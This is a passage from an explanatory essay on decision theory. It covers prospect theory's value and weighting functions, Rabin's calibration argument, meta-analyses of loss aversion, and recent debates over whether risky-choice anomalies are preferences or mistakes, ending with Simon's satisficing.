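Kahneman and Tversky explained these choices by changing the expected utility formula in two ways. In their version, people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually their present position, rather than their final wealth. People also weight outcomes by decision weights instead of probabilities.

Two questions from 1979 show why the reference point matters. One group imagined that they had just received 1,000 and chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000, and 84% took the 500. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Anyone who cared only about the final amount would have made the same choice in both cases.

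In the 1992 version of the theory, the value of a change x is

v(x) = x^α for a gain

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^β for a loss

Tversky and Kahneman estimated both exponents at 0.88. Because the exponents are below one, the difference between 100 and 200 feels larger than the difference between 1,100 and 1,200, for losses as well as gains. They estimated the loss-aversion coefficient, λ, at 2.25, so a loss weighs a little more than twice as much as an equal gain.

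The weight that people give to a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ at about 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, this turns a 5% chance into a weight of 0.13 and a 95% chance into 0.79, so people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A chance p of winning x, and otherwise nothing, is worth w(p) × v(x).

These numbers reproduce the common ratio effect. The sure 3,000 has a value of about 1,150 and the 80% chance of 4,000 about 900, so the sure sum has the higher value. When both probabilities are divided by four, to 25% and 20%, the 3,000 is worth about 335 and the 4,000 about 385. A certain outcome has a weight of 1 and an 80% chance a weight of only 0.61, but the weights for 25% and 20% are nearly the same, so the larger prize is then worth more.

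The 1979 version of prospect theory has a problem with lotteries that have several prizes. A 10% chance has a weight of 0.186 and a 5% chance has a weight of 0.132. If people weighted each prize separately, a lottery with a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99 would get a combined weight of 0.264, and people would prefer it to a 10% chance of $100, which is clearly better. Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people notice such cases and reject the worse option. The later version applies the weights to the chance of winning at least each amount, so the $100 keeps its weight of 0.132 and the $99 adds 0.054, for a total of 0.186.

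Tversky and Kahneman estimated all this from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three hours each choosing between gambles and lists of sure amounts. The point at which a student switched from the gamble to the sure amount showed what the gamble was worth to them. The median answers for gambles on $100 were:

| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | worth a sure gain of $14 | worth a sure gain of $78 |
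| Losing $100 | as bad as a sure loss of $8 | as bad as a sure loss of $84 |

The average results of these gambles are $5 and $95. The students therefore overpaid for a small chance of winning, as people do when they buy lottery tickets, and would also have overpaid to avoid a small chance of losing, as people do when they buy insurance. They were cautious about large chances of winning and took risks to escape a likely loss. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full fourfold pattern.

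### Refusing small bets

The students would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they could win about $202. In a calibration theorem published in 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin showed that expected utility has absurd consequences if it explains this caution without a reference point, by assuming that each extra dollar of total wealth adds less utility than the one before. If people who maximise expected utility in this way would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor they were, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars.

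The proof needs only arithmetic. Call the utility this person would lose with $100 one unit. Since they refuse the bet, gaining $110 is worth at most one unit to them. Once they are $110 richer they refuse it again, so the next $110 is worth no more than the $100 they would then be risking. That $100 is the top part of the first $110, where each dollar adds least, so it is worth at most 10/11 of a unit. The third $110 is worth at most (10/11)² of a unit, and so on for ever:

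1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11

No gain, however large, is worth more than 11 units. Losses, by contrast, hurt more as they add up. When the person is already $200 down and refuses the bet, losing a third $100 must hurt at least as much as winning back $110 would help. That $110 is the second $100 they lost plus $10 of the first. So each $100 lost hurts at least as much as the one before it plus a tenth of the one before that, which gives minimums of 1, 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.31 units and so on. Losing ten of them hurts by more than 14 units, and no prize can make up for that.

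Rabin's argument also holds for people who refuse the bet only below a certain level of wealth. If someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 they must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670, whatever their attitude to risk above $350,000.

Loss aversion explains why a person would refuse the small bet but not the large one. If λ is 2.25 and we ignore the other parts of prospect theory, a loss of $100 weighs as much as a gain of $225, so the person turns down a bet that could win them only $110. A loss of $1,000 weighs as much as a gain of $2,250, so they accept a bet that could win them $2,500.

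According to Schechter's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2006), James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied that Rabin's problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income. The reply works, but measuring income from a person's present position amounts to using a reference point, so Cox and Sadiraj concede much of what Kahneman and Tversky wanted. Dropping the independence axiom does not by itself avoid the problem. Safra and Segal show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (2008) that arguments like Rabin's also apply to a general class of theories without that axiom.

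### How large is loss aversion?

Rabin's argument has force only if people refuse small bets, and researchers now disagree about whether they do. The loss-aversion value of 2.25 became standard, and economists used it in simulations of share prices, although it is the median for those 25 students, who received $25 whatever they chose. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combines 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The mean is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. A few very high estimates pull the mean up. In the 2021 draft, the median is 1.69, and about 94% of the estimates are above one, meaning that losses count for more than gains.

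Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart found a loss aversion coefficient of only 1.31 in their 2018 meta-analysis. They used a much smaller set of studies, with 19 estimates from 17 articles, because they accepted only published experiments on bets that mix gains with losses and for which they could get the original data. They fitted a single version of prospect theory, with the same exponent for gains and losses, to all the data instead of using the published estimates.

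That last choice can change the estimate of λ a good deal, because λ depends on the unit of money when the two exponents are allowed to differ. Suppose someone's choices in dollars give exponents of 0.9 for gains and 0.8 for losses, with a λ of 2. The same choices entered in cents give a λ of about 3.2. Averaging such figures across studies mixes differences between people with differences in the units researchers used.

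Measured loss aversion also depends on the task. Many researchers show people a list of bets in which the possible gain stays fixed and the possible loss grows. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, point out a flaw in one such list, which offers an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. Someone who refuses all four bets gets a λ of 10, someone who accepts only the first gets 4, and the other possible scores are 2, 1.33 and 0. A person who picked a stopping point at random would therefore average about 3.5 without having any view about losses. Zeif and Yechiam also found that people took fewer risks on small bets when the losses grew down the list (mean λ of 1.59) than when the same bets came in random order (1.32).

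Five further studies, with 2,001 people in all, spread the losses evenly above and below the gains and presented the bets in random order. Loss aversion disappeared for small sums. It was faint at an average loss of $40, where the mean λ (the weight given to losses relative to gains) was 1.16, and clear at $100, where the mean was 1.54. At that level, the average person would still refuse Rabin's bet of $100 against $110, but loss aversion for smaller sums is too weak to make them refuse $10 against $11.

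Poor list designs probably do not explain the whole gap between 1.955 and 1.31, since Brown and colleagues looked for features of the studies that went with higher estimates and found few that mattered much. A third meta-analysis, by Nico Neumann and Ulf Böckenholt (2014), covers consumers' choices between brands and gives an estimate of 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. People seem to weigh substantial losses more heavily than equal gains, though by less than the textbook figure, and they may weigh losses and gains of a few dollars almost equally.

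### Do the results replicate?

The results of the 1979 questions have mostly replicated. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues, in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), put 17 of the questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the sums of money to suit current local values. The results replicated for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions on which Kahneman and Tversky based their argument. Most of the effects were smaller than in 1979, and the least reliable was the switch from avoiding risk with gains to taking risks with losses. Olivier l'Haridon and Ferdinand Vieider (2019) fitted prospect theory to the choices of nearly 3,000 students in 30 countries. They found that students in every country judged outcomes against a reference point and weighted probabilities unevenly, although the size of the effects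 varied between countries.

Ruggeri and colleagues reused the original questions, so their replication does not show that the effects would appear with different questions. The common ratio effect in particular depends on the numbers. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) reanalysed 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that the effect was more likely when the experimenter divided the probabilities by a large number and when the smaller prize was close to the larger one. Kahneman and Tversky's question, which used prizes of 3,000 and 4,000 and divided the probabilities by four, was a favourable case for the effect. In a separate paper, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko found that the Allais paradox tends to reverse when the best and worst outcomes of the risky lottery are equally likely.

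Some economists have argued that the common ratio effect could be noise. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so random errors have more influence on the second choice and push the answers towards an even split. Simple noise of this kind could turn an 80% majority into 55%, but it could not produce a 65% majority for the other option. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues separated noise from preference without assuming a particular model of either, and concluded that noise cannot explain the effect. Their result doesn't show whether people would keep the preference if they found lotteries easier to evaluate.

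### Present bias

People also change their minds as a reward gets closer. Many would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. A person who discounts the future at a constant rate would give the same answer to both questions, because the extra wait is one day each time. In the usual model of present bias, associated with the economist David Laibson, a stream of rewards is worth u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …), where δ is the ordinary discount factor and β, a number below one, reduces the value of everything that is not immediate. If β is 0.9 and δ is almost one, the $110 tomorrow is worth about $99 today, so the person takes the $100. A month ahead, β applies to both sums, so they prefer the $110. After 30 days, they will want to switch to the $100. The evidence for present bias is stronger for unpleasant work than for money, perhaps because people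 who receive cash today do not have to spend it today.

### How consistent are people?

These results don't rule out that each person's choices fit some utility function. Testing that requires many choices by the same person at varying prices. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran such a test on 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person saw 25 budget lines and chose how to divide their points between two accounts on each. The slope of the line varied, so each account was sometimes the cheaper one to fill. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid out one of its two accounts, each with probability one half.

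Suppose a point in account X costs 1 and a point in account Y costs 2 on one budget line, the costs are reversed on another, and the budget is 100 on both. Someone who chooses 20 X and 40 Y on the first line has turned down 40 X and 20 Y, which would have cost only 80. If they choose 40 X and 20 Y on the second line, they have turned down 20 X and 40 Y, which would again have cost only 80. Each choice implies that they prefer it to the other, so no utility function in which more is better can fit both. Economists measure such contradictions with Sydney Afriat's index, which is based on how far every budget would have to shrink before the contradictions disappear. Here the budgets would have to shrink by 20%, so the score is 0.8. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

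The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. Those with more income or education scored slightly higher, and young people scored about 0.05 higher than old people. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though each person faced 50 lines and so had more opportunities to contradict themselves. Real participants scored well above simulated random choosers. In the simulations in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022), about 92% of random choosers contradicted themselves at least once in 20 choices, and nearly all did so in 40.

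People can score highly and still make poor choices. Someone who always puts everything into account X is perfectly consistent, but would do better to favour whichever account is cheaper, since both are equally likely to pay out. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added to each person's record a mirror image of every choice, with the two accounts swapped. The average score then fell from 0.881 to 0.733. A high score also does not show that someone maximises expected utility. Many participants' choices fitted a utility function that especially favours an equal split, which pays the same amount whichever account the computer picks. Someone with such preferences could also show the common ratio effect.

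Choi and colleagues treated the consistency score as a measure of how well a person makes decisions in general. Among households with similar income and education, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score of the person who managed the finances was associated with 15 to 19% more wealth. Nitsch and colleagues doubt that the score is reliable enough for this use. If it measures a lasting trait, someone who scores above average once should do so again. Researchers check this with a correlation, where values below 0.5 count as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate and above 0.75 as good. In a preregistered experiment with 148 people, retests in the same session gave values between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on how the screen displayed the options. The Dutch data, split in half, gave 0.50. None of the eight datasets that Nitsch and colleagues examined, with more than 1,600 people in total, showed good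 reliability.

Careless answers do not seem to be the main reason the scores are unreliable, since letting people revise some of their choices did not make them more reliable. More likely, most people are highly consistent and differ little from one another. The average score predicted a person's next score about twice as accurately as their own previous score did. This undermines attempts to rank people by rationality, including the link with wealth, but it helps economists who want to describe most people with a utility function. Even so, budget experiments present every choice in the same form, so they do not show whether the same people would reverse a choice if a gain were described as a loss, as Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did over the 1,500.

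## Are those failures preferences, mistakes or misunderstandings?

The typical student in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment would have paid $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, $3 more than the average loss. Prospect theory describes this choice well, but economists disagree about what the extra $3 represents. If the student would still think $8 a fair price after careful thought, the extra $3 reflects a preference. It then belongs in her utility function, and a government that banned such insurance would make her worse off. If she would have offered $5 had she found the problem easier, the extra $3 is a mistake. Economists still have to allow for it when predicting what she will buy, but should leave it out when judging what is good for her. She may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by thinking she would get the $8 back, in which case economists can learn only about the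 experiment from her answer.

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's goals and calculated perfectly would choose differently for them. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut can be sensible for someone with little time and still lead to a choice the planner would change. In their account, people can go wrong by misunderstanding their options or the consequences, or by failing to pick the best of the options they understand. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove a person's goals wrong. If someone knows all the health effects of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further fact would prove them wrong.

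### Noisy estimates

Many economists now suspect that a large part of what looks like preference comes from cognitive noise, meaning random imprecision in how the mind represents quantities or works out the best choice. Enke (2024), in *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics*, gives examples of questions about themselves that people find hard to answer. If the interest rate rises from 0% to 4%, how much more of your income should you save? Would you rather have a 30% chance of $120 or an 85% chance of $40? People may know all the facts and still be unsure which answer suits them best.

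Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, model this with a person who does not know the best answer, a\*, and arrives at an estimate by thinking about it. The estimate is right on average but has a random error with standard deviation σₐ. The person also has a default answer, d, which they would give before looking at the details, and a sense of how widely the best answers usually spread around it, σ₀. They combine the estimate and the default, and on average their answer is

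a = λa\* + (1 − λ)d

λ = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₐ²)

The weight λ falls as the estimate gets noisier, so an unsure person stays closer to the default.

Suppose someone is judging a chance of winning, and their default guess is 50%. The chances they usually meet have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around that default, and their estimate has an error of 10 points. The weight they put on their estimate, λ, is then 20²/(20² + 10²) = 0.8. They treat a 10% chance as 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18%, and a 90% chance as 82%. They will overpay for long shots and underpay for near-certainties, which looks like the probability weighting in prospect theory, although they have no taste for long shots. With an error of 20 points, λ would fall to 0.5 and they would treat the 10% chance as 30%.

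Leaning on the default makes sense for someone who cannot get rid of the noise. In the example it cuts the typical error from 10 points to about 9, because it corrects many estimates that are too high or too low by chance. But it also causes a consistent error at the extremes.

This simple version wrongly implies that people treat a 0% chance as 10%, when nobody pays for a ticket that cannot win. Enke and colleagues therefore let the noise vary. It is zero at what they call simple points, where the best answer is obvious, and grows with distance from them. A person's response to probability is then steep near 0% and 100% and flat in between, much like the weighting curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated.

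Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford applied the same idea to sums of money in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2021). They assumed that people perceive amounts of money with errors that grow in proportion to the amount, so $10 and $20 are easier to tell apart than $110 and $120. In their model, the mind pulls each amount towards a typical one, which may depend on the amounts the person has seen recently. This makes the ratio between any two amounts seem smaller than it is. If the exponent λ is 0.8, a ratio of 2.2 seems like 2.2^0.8, or about 1.9.

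If this person is offered a choice between a sure $10 and a coin toss that pays $22 on heads, they should take the toss, because they want only to win as much as possible on average and the toss pays $11 on average. But a toss is worth taking only if the prize is at least twice the sure sum, and $22 seems to them only 1.9 times as large as $10, so they take the $10. The prize would have to reach about $24 for them to usually prefer the toss. The same would happen with $1,000 and $2,200, because only the ratio matters. Khaw, Li and Woodford can therefore explain caution over small sums without assuming that each extra dollar of wealth adds much less utility than the last, an assumption that Rabin showed has absurd consequences. Because the noise varies between occasions, they can also explain why the same person sometimes takes the toss and sometimes does not.

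For losses, the same arithmetic predicts risk-taking instead of caution. An even chance of losing $22 seems slightly better than a sure loss of $10, so the person gambles, as many of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did. The account does less well with Rabin's own example, in which a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If gains and losses shrink in the same way, the $110 still seems larger than the $100 and the person should accept. Explaining the refusal requires a further assumption, such as that people judge gains with more noise than losses, or that they are loss averse after all.

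### Thirty experiments

Enke and colleagues looked for cognitive noise in decisions other than gambles. They ran 30 main experiments on topics such as saving, work, taxes, charity, voting and forecasting. Including follow-ups, they collected about 89,000 decisions from 8,200 people. In each experiment they changed one relevant fact from round to round, such as the wage or the interest rate. After every decision they asked participants how certain they were that it was their best one.

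In one task, people acted as a coach who divides training hours between two horses and receives a known share of each horse's prize money. The coach should give a horse more hours as the coach's share of its prize money rises. Participants adjusted their hours too little, so they gave too much time to the horse that was less valuable to them and too little to the other. Unsure participants did this more than confident ones. Enke and colleagues call this weakened response behavioural attenuation.

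In 28 of the 30 experiments, decisions responded less to the facts when people were less sure of their choice. The other two, on precautionary saving and the prisoner's dilemma, showed almost no link. The link was statistically significant at the 10% level or better in 26 experiments. When people's stated chance of having missed their best decision rose from zero to 50%, their response to the facts fell by a third on average, and by 87% in an experiment on how much work people would do at different wages. Paying people ten times as much in five of the tasks made little difference.

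The evidence is strongest in the eight experiments that had a correct answer, like the one about the horses. In those, a weak response is a mistake by definition, and unsure people made larger mistakes (the correlation averaged 0.31). The other experiments had no correct answer, and Enke and colleagues infer imperfect choice from the similar pattern. But somebody who hardly cares whether they do 10 tasks or 12 might respond weakly to the wage and also feel unsure, without making a mistake. The pattern also does not always hold. When participants in a study by Bernheim and colleagues chose between lotteries, those who felt less confident responded more strongly to changes in the sums and probabilities.

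Enke and colleagues also showed people one decision at a time, with a single fact that changed. People may react more sharply when they can compare cases, as a worker can who remembers last year's wage. Two follow-up experiments in which people compared several cases directly gave mixed results. Enke and colleagues do not think that noise explains everything. They point out that dividing money with a stranger would be easy if people were purely selfish, and that people find it hard partly because they care about fairness.

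### Lotteries without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, removed the risk from lotteries to see whether the patterns described by prospect theory would disappear too. Participants saw a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, Oprea would open one box at random and pay what it held. In the version he calls a mirror, he would pay the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who would accept less than $22.50 for that mirror would lose money. In most tasks, participants valued the boxes by going down a list of sure sums that rose in $1 steps and marking where they began to prefer the sum to the boxes.

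The 673 participants overvalued mirrors in which few boxes held money and undervalued mirrors in which most did, about as strongly as they did with lotteries. They also showed loss aversion when they could not lose money. In one task, they could take nothing or accept a set of boxes in which half cost them $10 and half paid a larger sum. A mirror of this kind is certain to pay something ($2 if the paying boxes hold $14), so refusing it is an error. People who strayed furthest from the correct value with mirrors also tended to stray furthest from the average payment with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour prospect theory describes consists of mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to value. He argued that this behaviour tells us little about their taste for risk and that economists should leave it out when they judge what is good for people.

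Early in 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu replied that the experiment had confused its participants. Simonsohn set out their analysis on the blog Data Colada. Oprea had used multiple-choice questions to check that participants understood the boxes, and 75% of participants got at least one wrong. Most of the others valued mirrors at what they were worth and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of all Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. The rate was 12.4% even among those who answered every question correctly, which was higher than in any of the earlier experiments.

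Simonsohn also explained how confusion could produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who marks a list running from $0 to $25 at random will value any lottery at $12.50 on average. That is far too much for a 10% chance of $25, worth $2.50 on average, and far too little for a 90% chance, worth $22.50. In the formula above, this person has a λ of zero and a default in the middle of the list. Wu therefore ran an experiment without lists, in which people chose between two options, so that random answers would push the results towards an even split. People took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the choices involved lotteries, as prospect theory predicts, but not when they involved mirrors. Support for prospect theory was still modest, since only about half of the participants took the 10% lottery.

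Oprea answered in March 2025 with his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*. He pointed out that his critics had discarded three quarters of the participants and switched from averages to medians. Among people with no errors on the questions, the average value they gave a mirror still differed from its true worth in every task, in the direction that prospect theory predicts. He also said the questions were there to teach people the rules, not to measure confusion. People were corrected after each wrong answer, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half between the first and the last. He thought many early errors came from people who saw no reason to try hard. Finally, he said his argument rested on the correlation between a person's errors with mirrors and the same person's behaviour with lotteries, and did not need the two to produce the same values.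 This correlation was about as strong among those who had made no errors on the questions.

The dispute about averages and medians arises because both sides' figures are correct. Suppose that of 100 people, 60 value a mirror at the $2.50 it is worth and the other 40 value it at $8 on average. The median is $2.50 and the average is $4.70. Most people who understood the questions made no error with mirrors, so such errors cannot explain why they departed from the average payment with lotteries. A sizeable minority did err, mostly in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and Oprea's explanation may well be right for them. Errors on a long shot can also be larger upward than downward, because a person can overvalue $2.50 by more than $20 but can undervalue it by only $2.50.

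In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea argued that he built the mirrors to detect what Simonsohn calls measurement error. If people cope with a hard valuation by marking the middle of a list, economists who read their answers as a taste for risk will make the mistake he describes. Oprea is right that this affects lists in general. But the size of the effect depends on how many people answer carelessly, and Simonsohn's comparison with earlier experiments suggests that Oprea's experiment had many more of them than usual.

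Peter Wakker, a specialist in prospect theory, accepts Oprea's basic finding but disputes his interpretation of it. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he points out that Kahneman and Tversky never described these patterns as rational. In 1979 they wrote that the departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". They derived the patterns from the way people perceive changes in brightness, loudness and temperature, and did not confine them to risk. Finding the same patterns without risk therefore supports prospect theory. Wakker thinks many readers missed this because economists usually use "preference" to mean whatever ranking a person's choices reveal, while Oprea used it only for a ranking that reflects the person's real interests, as he explained in a footnote.

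Wakker's objection settles what Oprea's result implies for prospect theory as a description of choice, but leaves the question about welfare open. Wakker and Oprea both regard the patterns as irrational. In 2001, Wakker and two colleagues proposed a way to remove probability weighting and loss aversion from people's choices to recover what they really want. Anyone who uses such a method needs to know that the patterns are errors. Neither Kahneman and Tversky's opinion nor a mechanism shared with perception can establish that for a particular person's choice.

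### Three tests for an improvable choice

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of telling whether such failures are preferences, mistakes or misunderstandings, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They focused on caution over small sums and on the common ratio effect, the switch towards a riskier option when both probabilities fall in proportion. In their main experiment, people chose between a sure sum and a chance of $30. The sure sum was $1 above the gamble's average payoff in half of the choices and $1 below it in the other half. Against an 80% chance of $30, for instance, it was $25 or $23. A person who cared only about the average would take the sure sum half the time, but people took it 76% of the time. When the experimenters divided all the probabilities by five, the sure sum became a 20% chance of the same amount, and people chose it 17 percentage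 points less often.

The most established test is to check whether people understood the options. Bernheim and colleagues asked some participants to fill in a table before each choice, showing how likely each result was and what it would pay. Participants got 11% of these tables wrong. But they took the safe option slightly more often when the tables were right (75%) than when the tables were wrong (67%), and the common ratio effect was also larger when they were right. Misunderstanding therefore explains neither the caution nor the common ratio effect.

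Another test is to ask people how confident they are and to distrust choices made with low confidence. People put their confidence below 50 out of 100 in 11% of lottery choices. In those choices they took the safe option only 43% of the time, compared with 78% in the rest, and the common ratio effect reversed. By this test, risky choices are more likely to be mistakes than safe ones.

The third test, Oprea's, is to look for the same pattern in a task where it is certainly an error. Bernheim and colleagues replaced the chance of $30 with a sum to calculate, so that an 80% chance of $30 became 0.8 × $30 for certain. People picked the smaller amount 24% of the time, and their errors leaned the same way as their choices between lotteries. They took the option that needed no calculation 64% of the time, and 14 percentage points less often in the version with the smaller numbers. By this test,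 caution is a mistake, so the confidence test and this one lead to opposite conclusions about the same kinds of choice.

To see what people mean by low confidence, Bernheim and colleagues gave 600 new participants eight possible reasons for doubt, each with an example, and asked how far each reason applied. In half of the lottery choices they asked about, the main reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Any gamble can turn out badly, so this doubt does not mean that the person thinks another choice would have been better. People gave a main reason that implied a poor choice, such as not understanding the options or using an unreliable shortcut, in only 22% of cases. When 349 other people answered a confidence question that Enke and others had used in earlier work, the figure was 38%. These results also weaken the case for treating doubt as a sign of error in Enke and colleagues'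 experiments that had no correct answer, at least where the decisions involved risk.

The riskless test failed for a different reason, which is that some people took the riskless tasks for lotteries. Among participants who wrote down the payments first, 12% of the tables for riskless tasks showed at least one option as risky. In those cases people took the "safe" option 71% of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 points. In the others the figures were 53% and 4 points, close to the 50% and zero of someone who always picks the larger sum. Bernheim and colleagues then tried several ways of preventing the confusion, including a red box stating that the task involved no risk. They also ran a version close to Oprea's own, with 1,200 people. The results were:

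| | Lotteries: chose the safe option | Lotteries: common ratio effect | Riskless tasks: chose the "safe" option | Riskless tasks: common ratio pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| People wrote down the payments first | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Red box with a reminder | 77% | 14 points | 56% | 8 points |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 14 points | 60% | 4 points |
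| Oprea's format with a reminder | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points |
| Oprea's format, people with no comprehension errors | 81% | 16 points | 49% | none |

People were cautious about lotteries in every version, but the resemblance between lotteries and riskless tasks faded as they understood the riskless tasks better.

These experiments also bear on two of Oprea's replies. If errors on the comprehension questions reveal only a lack of effort, people who made no errors should show weaker patterns with lotteries too. In Bernheim and colleagues' data, these people showed slightly stronger patterns, although Oprea had found the opposite in his own data. If corrections remove confusion, errors during the instructions should not predict later ones. In the main experiment, these errors predicted later ones well, even though everyone had received corrections.

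### What remains of the complexity explanation

Some of the riskless pattern remains after all these precautions, and part of it seems to come from people's doubts about their own arithmetic. Bernheim and colleagues had 375 people calculate the riskless sums before choosing, and varied which of the two options needed a calculation. Most calculations were right. Yet when option B was worth more, people chose it 93% of the time if only A needed a calculation, and 84% of the time if only B did. Some people apparently avoided the option whose value they had calculated, in case they had got it wrong. Complexity clearly affects choice here by making people wary, but this wariness cannot explain why people are cautious about lotteries, where the risk is real however well they calculate. People also seem to approach the two kinds of task differently. In the experiment with the red box, 82% said they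 had made calculations for the riskless tasks, and only 48% for the lotteries.

The complexity explanation has more support when people value something than when they choose between two options. Bernheim and colleagues did not test overpaying for unlikely gains, which researchers usually measure with lists of sums of money. On such lists, both careless answers and random errors by people who are trying to answer well pull values towards the middle, so some of the probability weighting measured over the years is probably noise. The proportion is unknown but likely to be smaller in the earlier experiments, whose participants seldom gave incoherent answers.

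Caution over small sums and the common ratio effect may still not be preferences, because the check on understanding misses some errors. Bernheim and colleagues measured how many it missed on the riskless tasks, where they knew the right answers, and found that it missed about a quarter. It probably misses more with lotteries, which give people more ways to go wrong. A choice can pass every test that economists have and still be one that the person would change after more thought.

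Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested that possibility in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked participants which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them where their choices broke an axiom they had picked. Many changed their choices to fit the axiom, so their original choices look like mistakes by their own standards. Others kept their choices, and an economist who calls those choices errors would need some reason other than the axiom itself.

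## When does a simple rule do as well as optimising?

Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants where their lottery choices broke an axiom. People usually have to check their own decisions, which takes time, information and calculation, so they may do better to follow a simple rule. On some problems they lose almost nothing by doing so, and when they have little data, a simple rule can beat a careful calculation.

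### Good enough

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, wanted to replace the economists' ideal chooser with one whose knowledge and computing power are limited. His chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at the options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one, a procedure he named satisficing. The dividing line, called the aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they aren't. Someone choosing a job by features that are hard to trade off, such as salary, climate and prestige, can set a level for each and take the first job that meets them all.

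Simon's example is someone selling a house, who has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Suppose that one offer comes each week, that every price between $200,000 and $300,000 is equally likely, and that the seller has to take whatever comes in the third week, which is $250,000 on average. In the second week the seller should therefore refuse anything below $250,000. With that policy they can expect an average of $262,500 if they reach the second week, so in the first week they should refuse anything below $262,500. This optimal policy brings in about $269,500 on average. A simpler rule, asking for at least $260,000 in both of the first two weeks, brings in about $269,200. Holding out for $290,000 in both weeks brings in only about $258,500, so the simple rule does nearly as well as optimising only if the aspiration level, the lowest price the seller will accept, is roughly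 right.

To find the best policy, the seller also has to know how likely each price is. Simon worked out the general version and noted that it requires nearly complete information about future offers. He expected real sellers to start with a high price, watch what people offer and adjust the price.

In chess, a simple rule can save an enormous amount of calculation. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ variations. When he took two positions from the middle of a game and looked only for moves that led to clearly winning positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations.

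In a second paper, published in 1956, Simon asked how little an animal would have to compute to survive. His animal wanders at random until it sees food, then heads for it. Suppose that one point in 10,000 has food, that ten paths lead from every point, and that the animal sees three moves ahead, so each move reveals about 1,000 new points. Its chance of seeing food on any move is then about 9.5%. If it can make 50 moves between meals, it starves less than 1% of the time. If it saw only two moves ahead, it would starve about 60% of the time. The animal does no calculation in either case, and its survival depends on how far it sees, how long it can go without food and how the food is spread. *Simon’s satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a computer version of the model, shows that how directly the animal moves also matters when food is rare.

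### Take-the-best

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues built a research programme on the idea that the environment can make up for limited computation. Gigerenzer says he introduced the term "ecological rationality" because other researchers had taken over Simon's "bounded rationality", some using it to mean optimising under constraints and others to mean irrationality (*The rationality wars*, 2024). He argues that optimising is impossible when nobody can list everything that might happen, as with the launch of a new product, or when the problem is too big for any computer to solve, as with chess.

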